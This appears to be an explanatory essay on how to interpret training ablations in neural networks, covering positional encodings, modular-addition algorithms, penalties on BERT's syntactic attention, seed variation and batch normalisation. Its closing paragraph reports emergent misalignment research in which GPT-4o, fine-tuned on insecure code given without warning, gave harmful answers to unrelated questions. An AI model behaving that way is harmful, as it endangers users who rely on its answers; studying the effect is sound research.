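Gelberg and colleagues prove that if a text consists of one token repeated, a model that infers positions without encodings produces the same output at every position. Learned encodings avoid this limitation because they start each position from a different vector. Two models with almost the same perplexity can therefore treat the same text differently.

### Removing the encodings after training

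The differences are larger on texts longer than any used in training. Gelberg and colleagues cite the study by Kazemnejad and colleagues as an early sign that models without encodings perform better on such texts. They also trained three models with half a billion parameters, each on 16 billion tokens. One had rotary encodings throughout, and one never had them. For the third, they removed the encodings after 14 billion tokens and continued training for the remaining 2 billion, a method they call DroPE.

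In the retrieval test, models had to report one or more labelled seven-digit numbers hidden in texts twice as long as the training texts. The table gives the range over three versions of this test.

| Rotary encodings | Perplexity at the training length | Numbers retrieved at twice that length |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 21.72 | 0% |
| For the first 14 billion tokens | 21.73 | 23.3–41.6% |
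| Never | 23.77 | 9.2–36.2% |

The first two models predict ordinary text equally well, but only one can retrieve anything from a longer text. Rotary encodings fail on longer texts because the larger distances produce rotations that were absent from the model's training. The best of the usual corrections raised retrieval to 16.5–21.1%. The comparison slightly favours DroPE, because the researchers adjusted one of its attention settings for the longer texts.

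In DroPE, the positional encodings themselves seem largely to help the network learn without being needed afterwards. Removing them halfway through training gave a perplexity of 22.42, so the model benefited from having them for longer, but it could finish training without them with almost no loss in performance.

Gelberg and colleagues also explain why encodings help early on. At the start of training, the token vectors are all much alike, so a head without encodings attends almost evenly to every position. This weakens the gradients that would make it favour a particular position, such as the previous token. As this explanation predicts, the gradients measured in untrained models were far smaller without encodings, especially in deeper layers.

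But the trained model needed its encodings until further training adapted its weights, whereas the rats with a silenced motor cortex pathway kept their skill without retraining. Even without explicit encodings, the DroPE model probably still needs position information, which it must now get through the causal mask.

The near-tie in perplexity comes from one figure per condition, and the researchers used a higher learning rate for the last 2 billion tokens of the DroPE run. They also applied the method to finished models with up to 7 billion parameters. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 60.6% on standard tests afterwards, compared with 60.3% before. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the altered model was trained on 20 billion more tokens than the original.

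### Two ways to add on a clock face

In addition modulo *p*, sums wrap around after *p*, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also began to answer correctly on pairs it had never seen. The researchers worked out how:

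1. The network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identities cos *w*(a + b) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(a + b) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(a + b − c), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.
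4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score about 0.998. Waves of different frequencies all peak at the correct answer but mostly cancel elsewhere, so adding them widens the gap. Removing the five frequencies this network used reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

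Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described a second one, the pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The clock algorithm adds 8 and 6 by adding their angles to get 420°, which is the same position as 60°, where 2 is.

The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points and uses its direction from the centre. For 8 and 6, that direction is 210°. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on one line through the centre, at either 30° or 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, so the answer is again 2. Each answer has its own pair of opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

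The distance of the midpoint from the centre affects the pizza's score:

Clock score = cos *w*(a + b − c)

Pizza score = |cos(*w*(a − b)/2)| × cos *w*(a + b − c)

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 210° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 30° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | None | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

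### Which networks learned which algorithm?

The clock has to multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because a head multiplies vectors by attention weights that depend on the input. The pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention a network could learn, using addition modulo 59:

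attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Setting α to 0 is a training ablation that removes learned attention. Networks with a low α tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with a high α the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher α in wider networks, and one very wide network learned the pizza algorithm even with normal attention. All the networks compared answered every held-out pair correctly.

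Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetry, compares how the scores respond to small changes in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. It should be close to 1 for the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two vectors. It was 0.99 in a typical network with constant attention and 0.33 in one with normal attention.

Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its spread among all pairs. In the pizza algorithm, that difference largely determines the score, so the ratio should be low. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with normal attention.

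Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how those networks add.

Zhong and colleagues argue that removing learned attention pushed the network towards a different algorithm, though accuracy alone would suggest that the removal made no difference. The retrained network shows that addition is possible without learned attention, but if they are right, it is a poor guide to what attention does in the baseline network.

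### Are they really different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They start from the finding that the input to most neurons in the first MLP layer has a simple form:

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the neurons together carry only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza. A plot of their inputs for all pairs of numbers forms a disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ are unrelated, the neurons keep the two numbers separate and the plot forms a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which doesn't match the clock either.

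The researchers downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one labelled a pizza and the other a clock, and both produced the disc. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each type and found that φ₁ and φ₂ were usually close with either constant or learned attention. The torus appeared when they changed the architecture so that the MLP received the vectors for *a* and *b* side by side instead of combined.

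This is good evidence that the first MLP layer receives much the same kind of information with or without learned attention, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results for gradient symmetry still differed strongly between the two settings. They also found that, with learned attention, a few neurons received an additional term that depends on *a* + *b*, which the clock's multiplication produces. Learned attention may therefore do a little of the multiplication, in which case the difference is one of degree.

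The answer also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes one strategy that covers the clock, the pizza and ordinary MLP networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave one.

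Networks can share this strategy and still differ in detail. Those that learn their own vectors for the numbers typically use a handful of frequencies. MLP networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, or 29 for addition modulo 59. The shared strategy may be enough to answer whether networks find a common solution, but understanding what attention contributes requires knowing which parts of the network perform the computation.

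### How much do separately trained models agree?

To attribute a difference to the training procedure, researchers have to compare it with the variation between seeds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes this comparison for modular addition with two learning rules. It uses a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations match apart from rotation and scale. Networks trained with different rules scored 0.69. Networks that shared a rule but had different seeds scored 0.57 under the standard rule and 0.74 under the modified one. Changing the rule made about as much difference as changing the seed, so the 0.69 doesn't by itself show an effect of the new rule.

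In the same work, sine and cosine functions suited to the clock algorithm explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza data, so a good fit doesn't rule out the pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance was stronger evidence against the pizza, because it was at least 0.976 in every network, far above the pizza's typical values. But high values don't identify the clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found them in their torus networks.

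In language models, some mechanisms recur across seeds but don't always appear in the same place. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that they developed very consistently across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of one model and found similar large-scale structure but also unexplained differences. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Rivière and Trott showing that the heads that help most in telling apart a word's senses appear in different layers depending on the seed.

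Two models can represent the same feature, such as plural nouns, with different directions in their activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that the features of two models trained from different seeds match once researchers rotate one model's activations to line up with the other's. Without that rotation, the models seem to have learned different features. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how strongly heads attend from one token to another, which researchers can compare directly across models.

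Before inferring anything about the baseline model from a retrained one, researchers therefore need to search the whole network for the mechanism, identifying it by its function. They need to do this in several networks trained with each procedure.

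## If the ability disappears, was the mechanism its cause?

When models trained without a mechanism also lack an ability, the mechanism may not be what produces the ability, because the change to the training procedure may have harmed the ability in some other way. This problem affects an experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Chen and colleagues penalised grammatical patterns of attention while training BERT, and the resulting models did worse on a test of grammar. They concluded that these patterns are necessary for learning grammar.

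### Grammar in BERT's attention heads

BERT is a masked language model, so it learns by predicting hidden tokens (15% of the text in this experiment) from the words on both sides.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. Linguists describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests" and the parent of "nests" is "builds". One head may link adjectives to their nouns, while another links verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS):

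1. For each head and each word, they find the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction.
2. For each type of relation, they choose the head that most often finds the correct parent.
3. UAS is the share of words for which the chosen heads find the correct parent.

UAS measures the model's internals. To measure what the model can do, the researchers used BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

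### A penalty on grammatical attention

To control the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

Loss = masked-word loss + λ × sum of γ(i, j) over all grammatically linked pairs of words

γ(i, j) = strongest attention from i to j in any head + strongest attention from j to i in any head

When λ is positive, attention between linked words raises the total loss, so training, which lowers that loss, suppresses the attention. A negative λ reverses the effect, and training promotes the attention. Suppose the strongest attention between two linked words is 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, so γ is 0.8. With λ at 0.001, the value the researchers used for brief suppression, 400 such pairs would add 0.32 to the loss.

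Because γ uses the strongest attention in any head, a model can't avoid the penalty by moving a link from one head to another. It could still spread the link thinly over many heads, or pass the information through a third word.

In normal training, UAS rose abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS then levelled off, and BLiMP began to rise abruptly. The table gives averages over three seeds.

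| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

The loss figures exclude the added term, so they measure only how well each model predicted hidden words. At 100,000 steps, the permanently suppressed models scored significantly lower on BLiMP than the others.

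### The case for necessity

The researchers had reason to doubt that the structure matters. Among 25 BERT models that another team had trained from different seeds, those with higher UAS did no better on BLiMP or at predicting hidden words.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* answers that chance differences between seeds may be too small to affect behaviour. All 25 models had formed the structure, with UAS between roughly 0.38 and 0.46. If grammar needs only a certain amount of the structure, and ordinary training always supplies it, comparing ordinary models can't reveal the need, just as a survey of well-fed people might find no link between vitamin C and scurvy. Such a threshold would also explain why promoting the structure left BLiMP at 0.74. In the promoted models, BLiMP began to rise before UAS had levelled off, which also fits a threshold.

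Changing the loss produces much larger differences in structure and provides the developmental causal evidence that Saphra's grid requires. When Chen and colleagues promoted the structure, UAS and BLiMP both rose earlier. When they used a penalty to suppress it throughout training, neither showed a clear abrupt rise. They also lifted the penalty at different steps to vary when the structure formed, and BLiMP consistently rose after UAS.

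These results are stronger evidence than the order of events in normal training, where one ability might appear after another just because it takes longer to learn. They show that something the penalty changes affects grammar, but the penalty may change more than the structure.

### One penalty, several effects

Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic if it affects several traits. For example, one of the *clh-1* mutations in worms reduced both touch sensitivity and fertility, but this doesn't show that reduced touch sensitivity made the worms less fertile. Similarly, a penalty that lowers both UAS and BLiMP may harm grammar for some reason other than the loss of specialised heads.

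The most obvious route is the flow of information. To choose between "themselves" and "himself", a model needs the information that "patients" is plural. The easiest way to get it is to attend to that word, and the penalty discourages this in every head, whether or not the head specialises in grammar. The drop in BLiMP scores may therefore show only that information has to pass between related words, which is a much weaker claim than that models need heads devoted to particular relations.

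Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention could affect some entangled factor, but argue that the penalty is narrowly targeted, so whatever matters should at least be closely associated with the structure. That is reasonable, but information flow between related words is also closely associated with the structure, so it could be the factor that matters.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could use a different penalty that limits how much any one head specialises in a relation but keeps the total attention between related words at its normal level. If BLiMP scores still fell, specialisation itself would matter. If they did not fall, the original drop probably came from blocking information.

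Researchers would also need to check whether any comparable restriction on attention does the same harm. They could take the grammatical links from a different sentence of the same length and penalise attention between the words in those positions. This would restrict attention over similar distances, but mostly between unrelated words. This control would serve the same purpose as random masking did for HAPAX.

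### Did the models simply learn less?

Suppression also made the models worse at predicting hidden words, so they may have done badly on BLiMP because they had learned less overall. Two results in the table cast doubt on this. The promoted models had the highest loss, yet scored 0.74 on BLiMP at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had reached about the same loss as the baseline had at 100,000 steps, but scored 0.62 on BLiMP, compared with the baseline's 0.74.

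The results on GLUE, a set of language tasks on which researchers fine-tune a model, support the same conclusion. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed models averaged 0.69 and the baseline 0.74. By 300,000 steps, the GLUE gap had shrunk, with averages of 0.73 and 0.74, while the gap on BLiMP had grown.

The damage therefore seems to be fairly specific to grammar. This isn't firmly established, because with three seeds per condition, the gap of 0.12 between models with the same loss is only about 2.2 times its standard error. Matching models by loss throughout training would be a better test than this single comparison.

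### A competing strategy

The suppressed models' loss fell sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the baseline's steep drop, and for a time they predicted hidden words better than both the baseline and the promoted models. Chen and colleagues infer that the penalty had helped these models learn an alternative strategy that normally competes with the grammatical one.

The suppressed models seem to use the general content of a longer stretch of text and rely less on local grammar. In tests that hid one word in short extracts of varying length, they improved first on the longest extracts and later on shorter ones. They also concentrated less of their attention on nearby words than the baseline did.

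Suppression therefore replaced one way of predicting words with another, and the new strategy may itself have hindered grammar learning. Researchers could test this by training with and without the penalty on texts too short for the new strategy to help much. If the strategy did hinder grammar learning, the penalty should lower BLiMP scores less than it does with longer texts.

### When the penalty ends

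In other runs, Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty partway through training. After a brief suppression, such as 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and rose more steeply than in the baseline. After longer suppression it formed later and more weakly, and when suppression lasted long enough, UAS never rose abruptly.

This resembles a critical period, a stretch of development when an intervention has lasting effects it wouldn't have at other times. Ranadive and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Achille and colleagues in which corrupted data early in training permanently harmed a network. In BERT, the benefits of brief suppression did not last, and the small advantage in loss at 100,000 steps had disappeared by 300,000.

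Models did worse on every measure when the penalty was lifted at around 6,000 steps, while the alternative strategy was taking hold, than when it was lifted earlier or later. Perhaps the models were partway between two strategies, but any change to the loss at that point might do harm. Researchers could test this by adding or removing an unrelated penalty of similar size at the same step.

Models released from suppression after this transition complicate a strict claim of necessity. They never had the abrupt rise in UAS, yet Chen and colleagues describe the damage to their performance, including on BLiMP, as limited. These models may have built enough of the structure gradually. Alternatively, some of the harm in the permanently suppressed models may have come from the continuing penalty rather than from failing to form the structure at the usual time.

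The reverse experiment would help decide between these readings. Researchers could train BERT normally until its BLiMP score has risen and then switch on the penalty. If the BLiMP score fell at once, the trained model would still depend on attention between related words. If it held steady while UAS fell, this attention would be needed only for learning, or not at all.

### Later evidence on syntax heads

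In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, which read only from left to right. With λ at 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell to almost zero, and at 0.01 it hardly rose. The unpenalised model had the highest BLiMP score, and scores were lower with stronger penalties.

This agrees with the BERT result but has the same weakness, because a stronger penalty also blocks more information. The penalised models' predictions tended to match human reading times better than the normal model's did. Aoyama and Wilcox also trained models with a penalty on copying attention, and that penalty lowered the loss-based measure of in-context learning. Testing those models on BLiMP would be an easy way to find out whether penalising a different kind of attention harms grammar too.

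A fully trained model may not rely much on its syntax heads. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 Small that attend from verbs to their subjects. Given "The flower by the bed is", the model should prefer "blooming", which suits the flower, to "made", which suits the bed. The researchers forced the four heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun, "bed". They scored the model's preference on a scale from 0, where it treats the bed as the subject, to 1, where it treats the flower as the subject.

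The average for sentences of this kind fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still usually favoured the true subject. The drop was not reliably larger than when four random heads were redirected, although a second measure, based on the model's predictions for all possible next words, showed a significant difference.

Timkey and Linzen suggest two explanations. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, or the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training in which they mattered more. The second explanation would fit a structure that models need only while learning. Timkey and Linzen couldn't test this explanation because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

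Pythia's public checkpoints show that a grammatical mechanism can change while the behaviour stays much the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how ten models with 410 million parameters and one with 1 billion learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. At step 512 of 143,000, every model got less than 2% of the test pairs right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%.

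The components responsible kept changing after that. In the largest model, two attention heads carried information about the subject early in training, but a different head did so later. The number of neurons involved generally shrank, and by the end, 18 neurons and one head could account for most of the behaviour. A penalty applied throughout training may suppress both the early and late versions of a mechanism, so a drop in ability can't show which version the ability depended on.

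### Penalising class-selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos also penalised an internal property during training, but they found little or no harm over a wide range of strengths. They measured how strongly each neuron in an image classifier favours one class:

Selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

M is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and R is its average activation for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then changed the loss:

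Loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Neither applies to the final layer, which has to be selective to name a class. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

With α at −1, ResNet18's average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity was only 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as the baseline's. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts. In VGG16, another image classifier, a fivefold cut in selectivity lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

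A network could avoid this penalty by spreading selectivity over several neurons. Suppose one neuron detects cats and another detects dogs. Two neurons that carry the sum and difference of those signals would hold the same information, though neither would respond to only one class.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations of neurons. A stronger penalty made even these combinations less selective overall, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single neurons into combinations. But the combinations were still more selective than single neurons, and the penalty hardly affected them in the last two convolutional layers.

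This result is easier to interpret than the drop in BERT's grammar score, because a penalty's side effects usually make a network worse. If accuracy doesn't fall, and the researchers have checked that the property declined, the network probably doesn't need as much of the property as it normally learns.

The cause of the two-point gain in accuracy is less clear, because the penalty might have helped through a side effect, such as reducing overfitting, rather than by lowering selectivity. Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and reduced it to about 25% when α was 5. This fits the idea that extra selectivity is harmful, but the reward could also have side effects.

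The later finding that a strong penalty does harm in the first epoch comes from more extreme conditions. Ranadive and colleagues set α to −20, well beyond the value at which Leavitt and Morcos saw serious damage, although they applied it only to the early and middle layers. When they kept this penalty on from the start, accuracy had still not recovered after 60 epochs.

The same penalty did little harm when it started later in training. This is a useful control, because a penalty that harmed networks just by restricting their neurons should have harmed them then too. Selectivity also peaks during the first few epochs, when removing the most selective neurons does more damage than it does later.

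But networks may be unusually fragile at the start of training, whatever researchers disturb. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also lowered accuracy. Both the reward and the penalty made the networks predict a few classes too often during the first epochs, which could have slowed learning by itself. Applying a similarly strong penalty to an unrelated property during the first epoch would show how much of the harm came from the loss of selectivity.

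## What else differs between the two trained models?

The penalty on BERT's attention may have harmed its grammatical ability by blocking information rather than by removing specialised heads. In a training ablation, the modified model may also learn from less data, train with settings chosen for a different model, or get an unlucky random seed. Any of these can look like the effect of a missing mechanism.

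| Difference | Likely error | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tuned only for the baseline | The missing element looks too important | Tune both procedures with the same effort |
| Fewer training tokens or parameters | The missing element looks too important | Remove the same amount of random data, or add parameters elsewhere |
| Higher overall loss | A general weakness looks like the loss of one ability | Also compare checkpoints with equal loss |
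| Slower learning | A delay looks like an inability | Train both models until their scores level off |
| Chance variation between seeds | A difference appears or disappears by luck | Train several seeds per condition |

Apart from chance, these differences usually handicap the modified model. They are therefore a bigger worry when an ability disappears than when it survives.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers often tune the learning rate and other settings for the baseline, then reuse them for the modified procedure. If the modified model does worse, it may only need different settings.

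Comparisons of optimisers show how much tuning can matter. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual baseline. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimisers and tuned each carefully. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and Hall attribute the larger claims to unequal tuning and poor evaluation.

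Older comparisons had the same problem. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) repeated experiments that had ranked four optimisers. After a wider search for good settings, all four reached nearly the same error. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam for training BERT with very large batches. Adam reached a loss of 1.277, compared with 1.342 for LAMB, a large-batch optimiser that had supposedly beaten it.

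In the comparisons with AdamW and LAMB, researchers had tuned the baseline too little, which made the new optimiser look better. Training ablations usually favour the baseline instead, because engineers have already refined it. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns about both errors and recommends comparable tuning budgets.

### Less data, higher loss and slower learning

Suppose researchers want to know whether dialogue teaches a model some ability. They delete all the dialogue, which makes up 10% of the training text, so the new model also learns from 10% fewer tokens. Training another model without a random 10% of the text shows how much the smaller quantity matters, as random masking did for HAPAX. Researchers could instead replace the dialogue with other text to keep the quantity constant, but the replacement text may also teach the ability.

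Removing part of an architecture also removes its parameters. Researchers can widen the remaining layers to restore the parameter count, although wider layers may also compensate more easily for the missing part. If the ability still disappears, a shortage of parameters is not the reason.

A model with a higher overall loss tends to do worse on many tests, so a drop on one of them is weak evidence about a specific ability. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss helps, but it introduces another bias. If the ability lowers the loss, a model without it can match the baseline's loss only by being better at something else, and it will usually have trained for longer. Researchers should therefore compare the models both at equal loss and after equal training.

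A model that learns slowly can look like one that will never learn. Anyone who had stopped training the modular-addition transformer early would have concluded that it could only memorise.

The two models may also be at different points in their learning-rate schedules, which usually lower the rate towards the end of training. Wen and Hall found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the rate falls, so each model should complete its schedule before the comparison.

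### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and researchers train three seeds per condition. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.6 points

With large samples, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier here is 2.78 and the interval extends about 4.5 points either way. If the modified models score 4 points lower on average, the interval runs from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 0.5.

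| Seeds per condition | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 points | ± 4.5 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | ± 2.9 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 20 | 0.6 points | ± 1.3 points |

The width of the interval matters just as much when the averages are equal. With three seeds, a measured difference of zero is compatible with a real loss of 4 points, so it can't show that the missing element was dispensable. To support that claim, researchers should decide in advance how large a drop they would consider unimportant, then train with enough seeds to rule out anything larger.

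With one run per condition, researchers can't estimate the standard deviation at all. If they know it from earlier work, the difference has to exceed 2.77 standard deviations, or about 5.5 points in this example. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies this rule to speech models and also calculates how many seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A standard approximation is:

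Seeds per condition ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Detecting a real 2-point difference in the example would take about 16 seeds per condition. One measure of how unequally the speech models treated different accents would require 94 seeds per condition. That figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from six runs.

Large effects need far fewer runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each. The averages differed by 7 to 12 standard deviations, and the worst run with one method beat the best run with the other on every measure.

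Adding more test questions does not remove the variation between training runs caused by different random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of questions.

Repeating only part of a run can also understate the variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used one run per condition because of limited resources, and estimated variation by repeating the last 10% of a baseline run with three different sets of data. The average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but all three runs shared the same starting weights and first 90% of training.

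Fixing one source of randomness may not help much either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a language model for each of three set-ups. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Giving both conditions the same data order would therefore leave most of the variation.

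Researchers who can't train many baseline models can sometimes use published ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) provides models trained from ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, but a study of two or three runs could easily miss the few outliers or mistake one for a real effect.

Seed variation also becomes a systematic bias if researchers report the best run instead of the average. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs scored substantially higher than the average run. If the baseline gets 20 runs and the modified procedure gets three, choosing the best of each favours the baseline.

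### Why does batch normalisation help?

Even a fair comparison can lead to a wrong explanation. During training, a batch normalisation layer rescales each activation using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of examples. The formula is the same as in the normalisation layers of Tian's networks. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added these layers to an image classifier and matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

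Ioffe and Szegedy credited the improvement from batch normalisation to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Each training step changes the early layers, which changes the inputs to later layers. The later layers must keep adjusting while they learn the task. Batch normalisation fixes the mean and variance of those inputs, which should make the task easier for the later layers to learn.

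The explanation was plausible, and networks did train more slowly without the layers. But removing a layer removes all its effects, so the slowdown could not show which of them mattered.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, separated the layer from its supposed benefit. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10:

1. a standard network without batch normalisation
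2. the same network with batch normalisation
3. a network with batch normalisation and random noise added after each of these layers

The noise had a non-zero mean and changed its distribution at every training step, so it restored the instability that batch normalisation was supposed to remove. The inputs to later layers were even less stable in the noisy network than in the standard one. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the network with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the standard network. The networks without noise reached a test accuracy of 83% with batch normalisation and 80% without it.

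The noise was strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped the standard network from training at all. However, random noise differs from the shifts that a network's own updates cause, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalisation often increased this change, which is further evidence against the original explanation.

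"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposes that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother. The gradient then changes less as the weights move, so the optimiser can safely take larger steps. The paper's measurements and proofs support this effect, and other kinds of normalisation that smoothed the landscape also helped training. But the paper doesn't test smoothness the way its noise experiment tested covariate shift, for example by keeping the layer while making the landscape rough again. The evidence against covariate shift is therefore stronger than the evidence that smoothness is the full explanation.

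Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, reached a related conclusion by controlling the learning rate. They trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, with five runs per condition:

| Learning rate | With batch normalisation | Without batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for both | Trains well in 165 epochs | Fails to train |
| 0.0001 for both | Similar accuracy | Similar accuracy |
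| The best rate for each | Higher accuracy, in 165 epochs | Lower accuracy, after about 2,400 epochs |

Batch normalisation looks indispensable, useless or helpful depending on the learning rate. Tuning the rate separately for the networks with and without it measures its total benefit. Using a low rate for both removes the benefit that comes from faster learning and leaves almost none. Bjorck and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation helps mainly by allowing higher learning rates.

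They attribute this to the size of the activations. Without normalisation, a large update can make activations grow from layer to layer until the loss explodes. Normalising only the output of the last block allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the full improvement in accuracy. This explanation is compatible with the one based on a smoother loss landscape, since both explain why larger steps become safe.

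Later works still disagree about why batch normalisation works. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) calls the reasons for the layer's success poorly understood and proposes that it adapts the network's internal boundaries to the training data. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats covariate shift and smoothness as complementary explanations but considers smoothness easier to test. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents batch normalisation as a solution to covariate shift.

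### Insecure code and its controls

Experiments on emergent misalignment show how matched data can narrow down the cause of an effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

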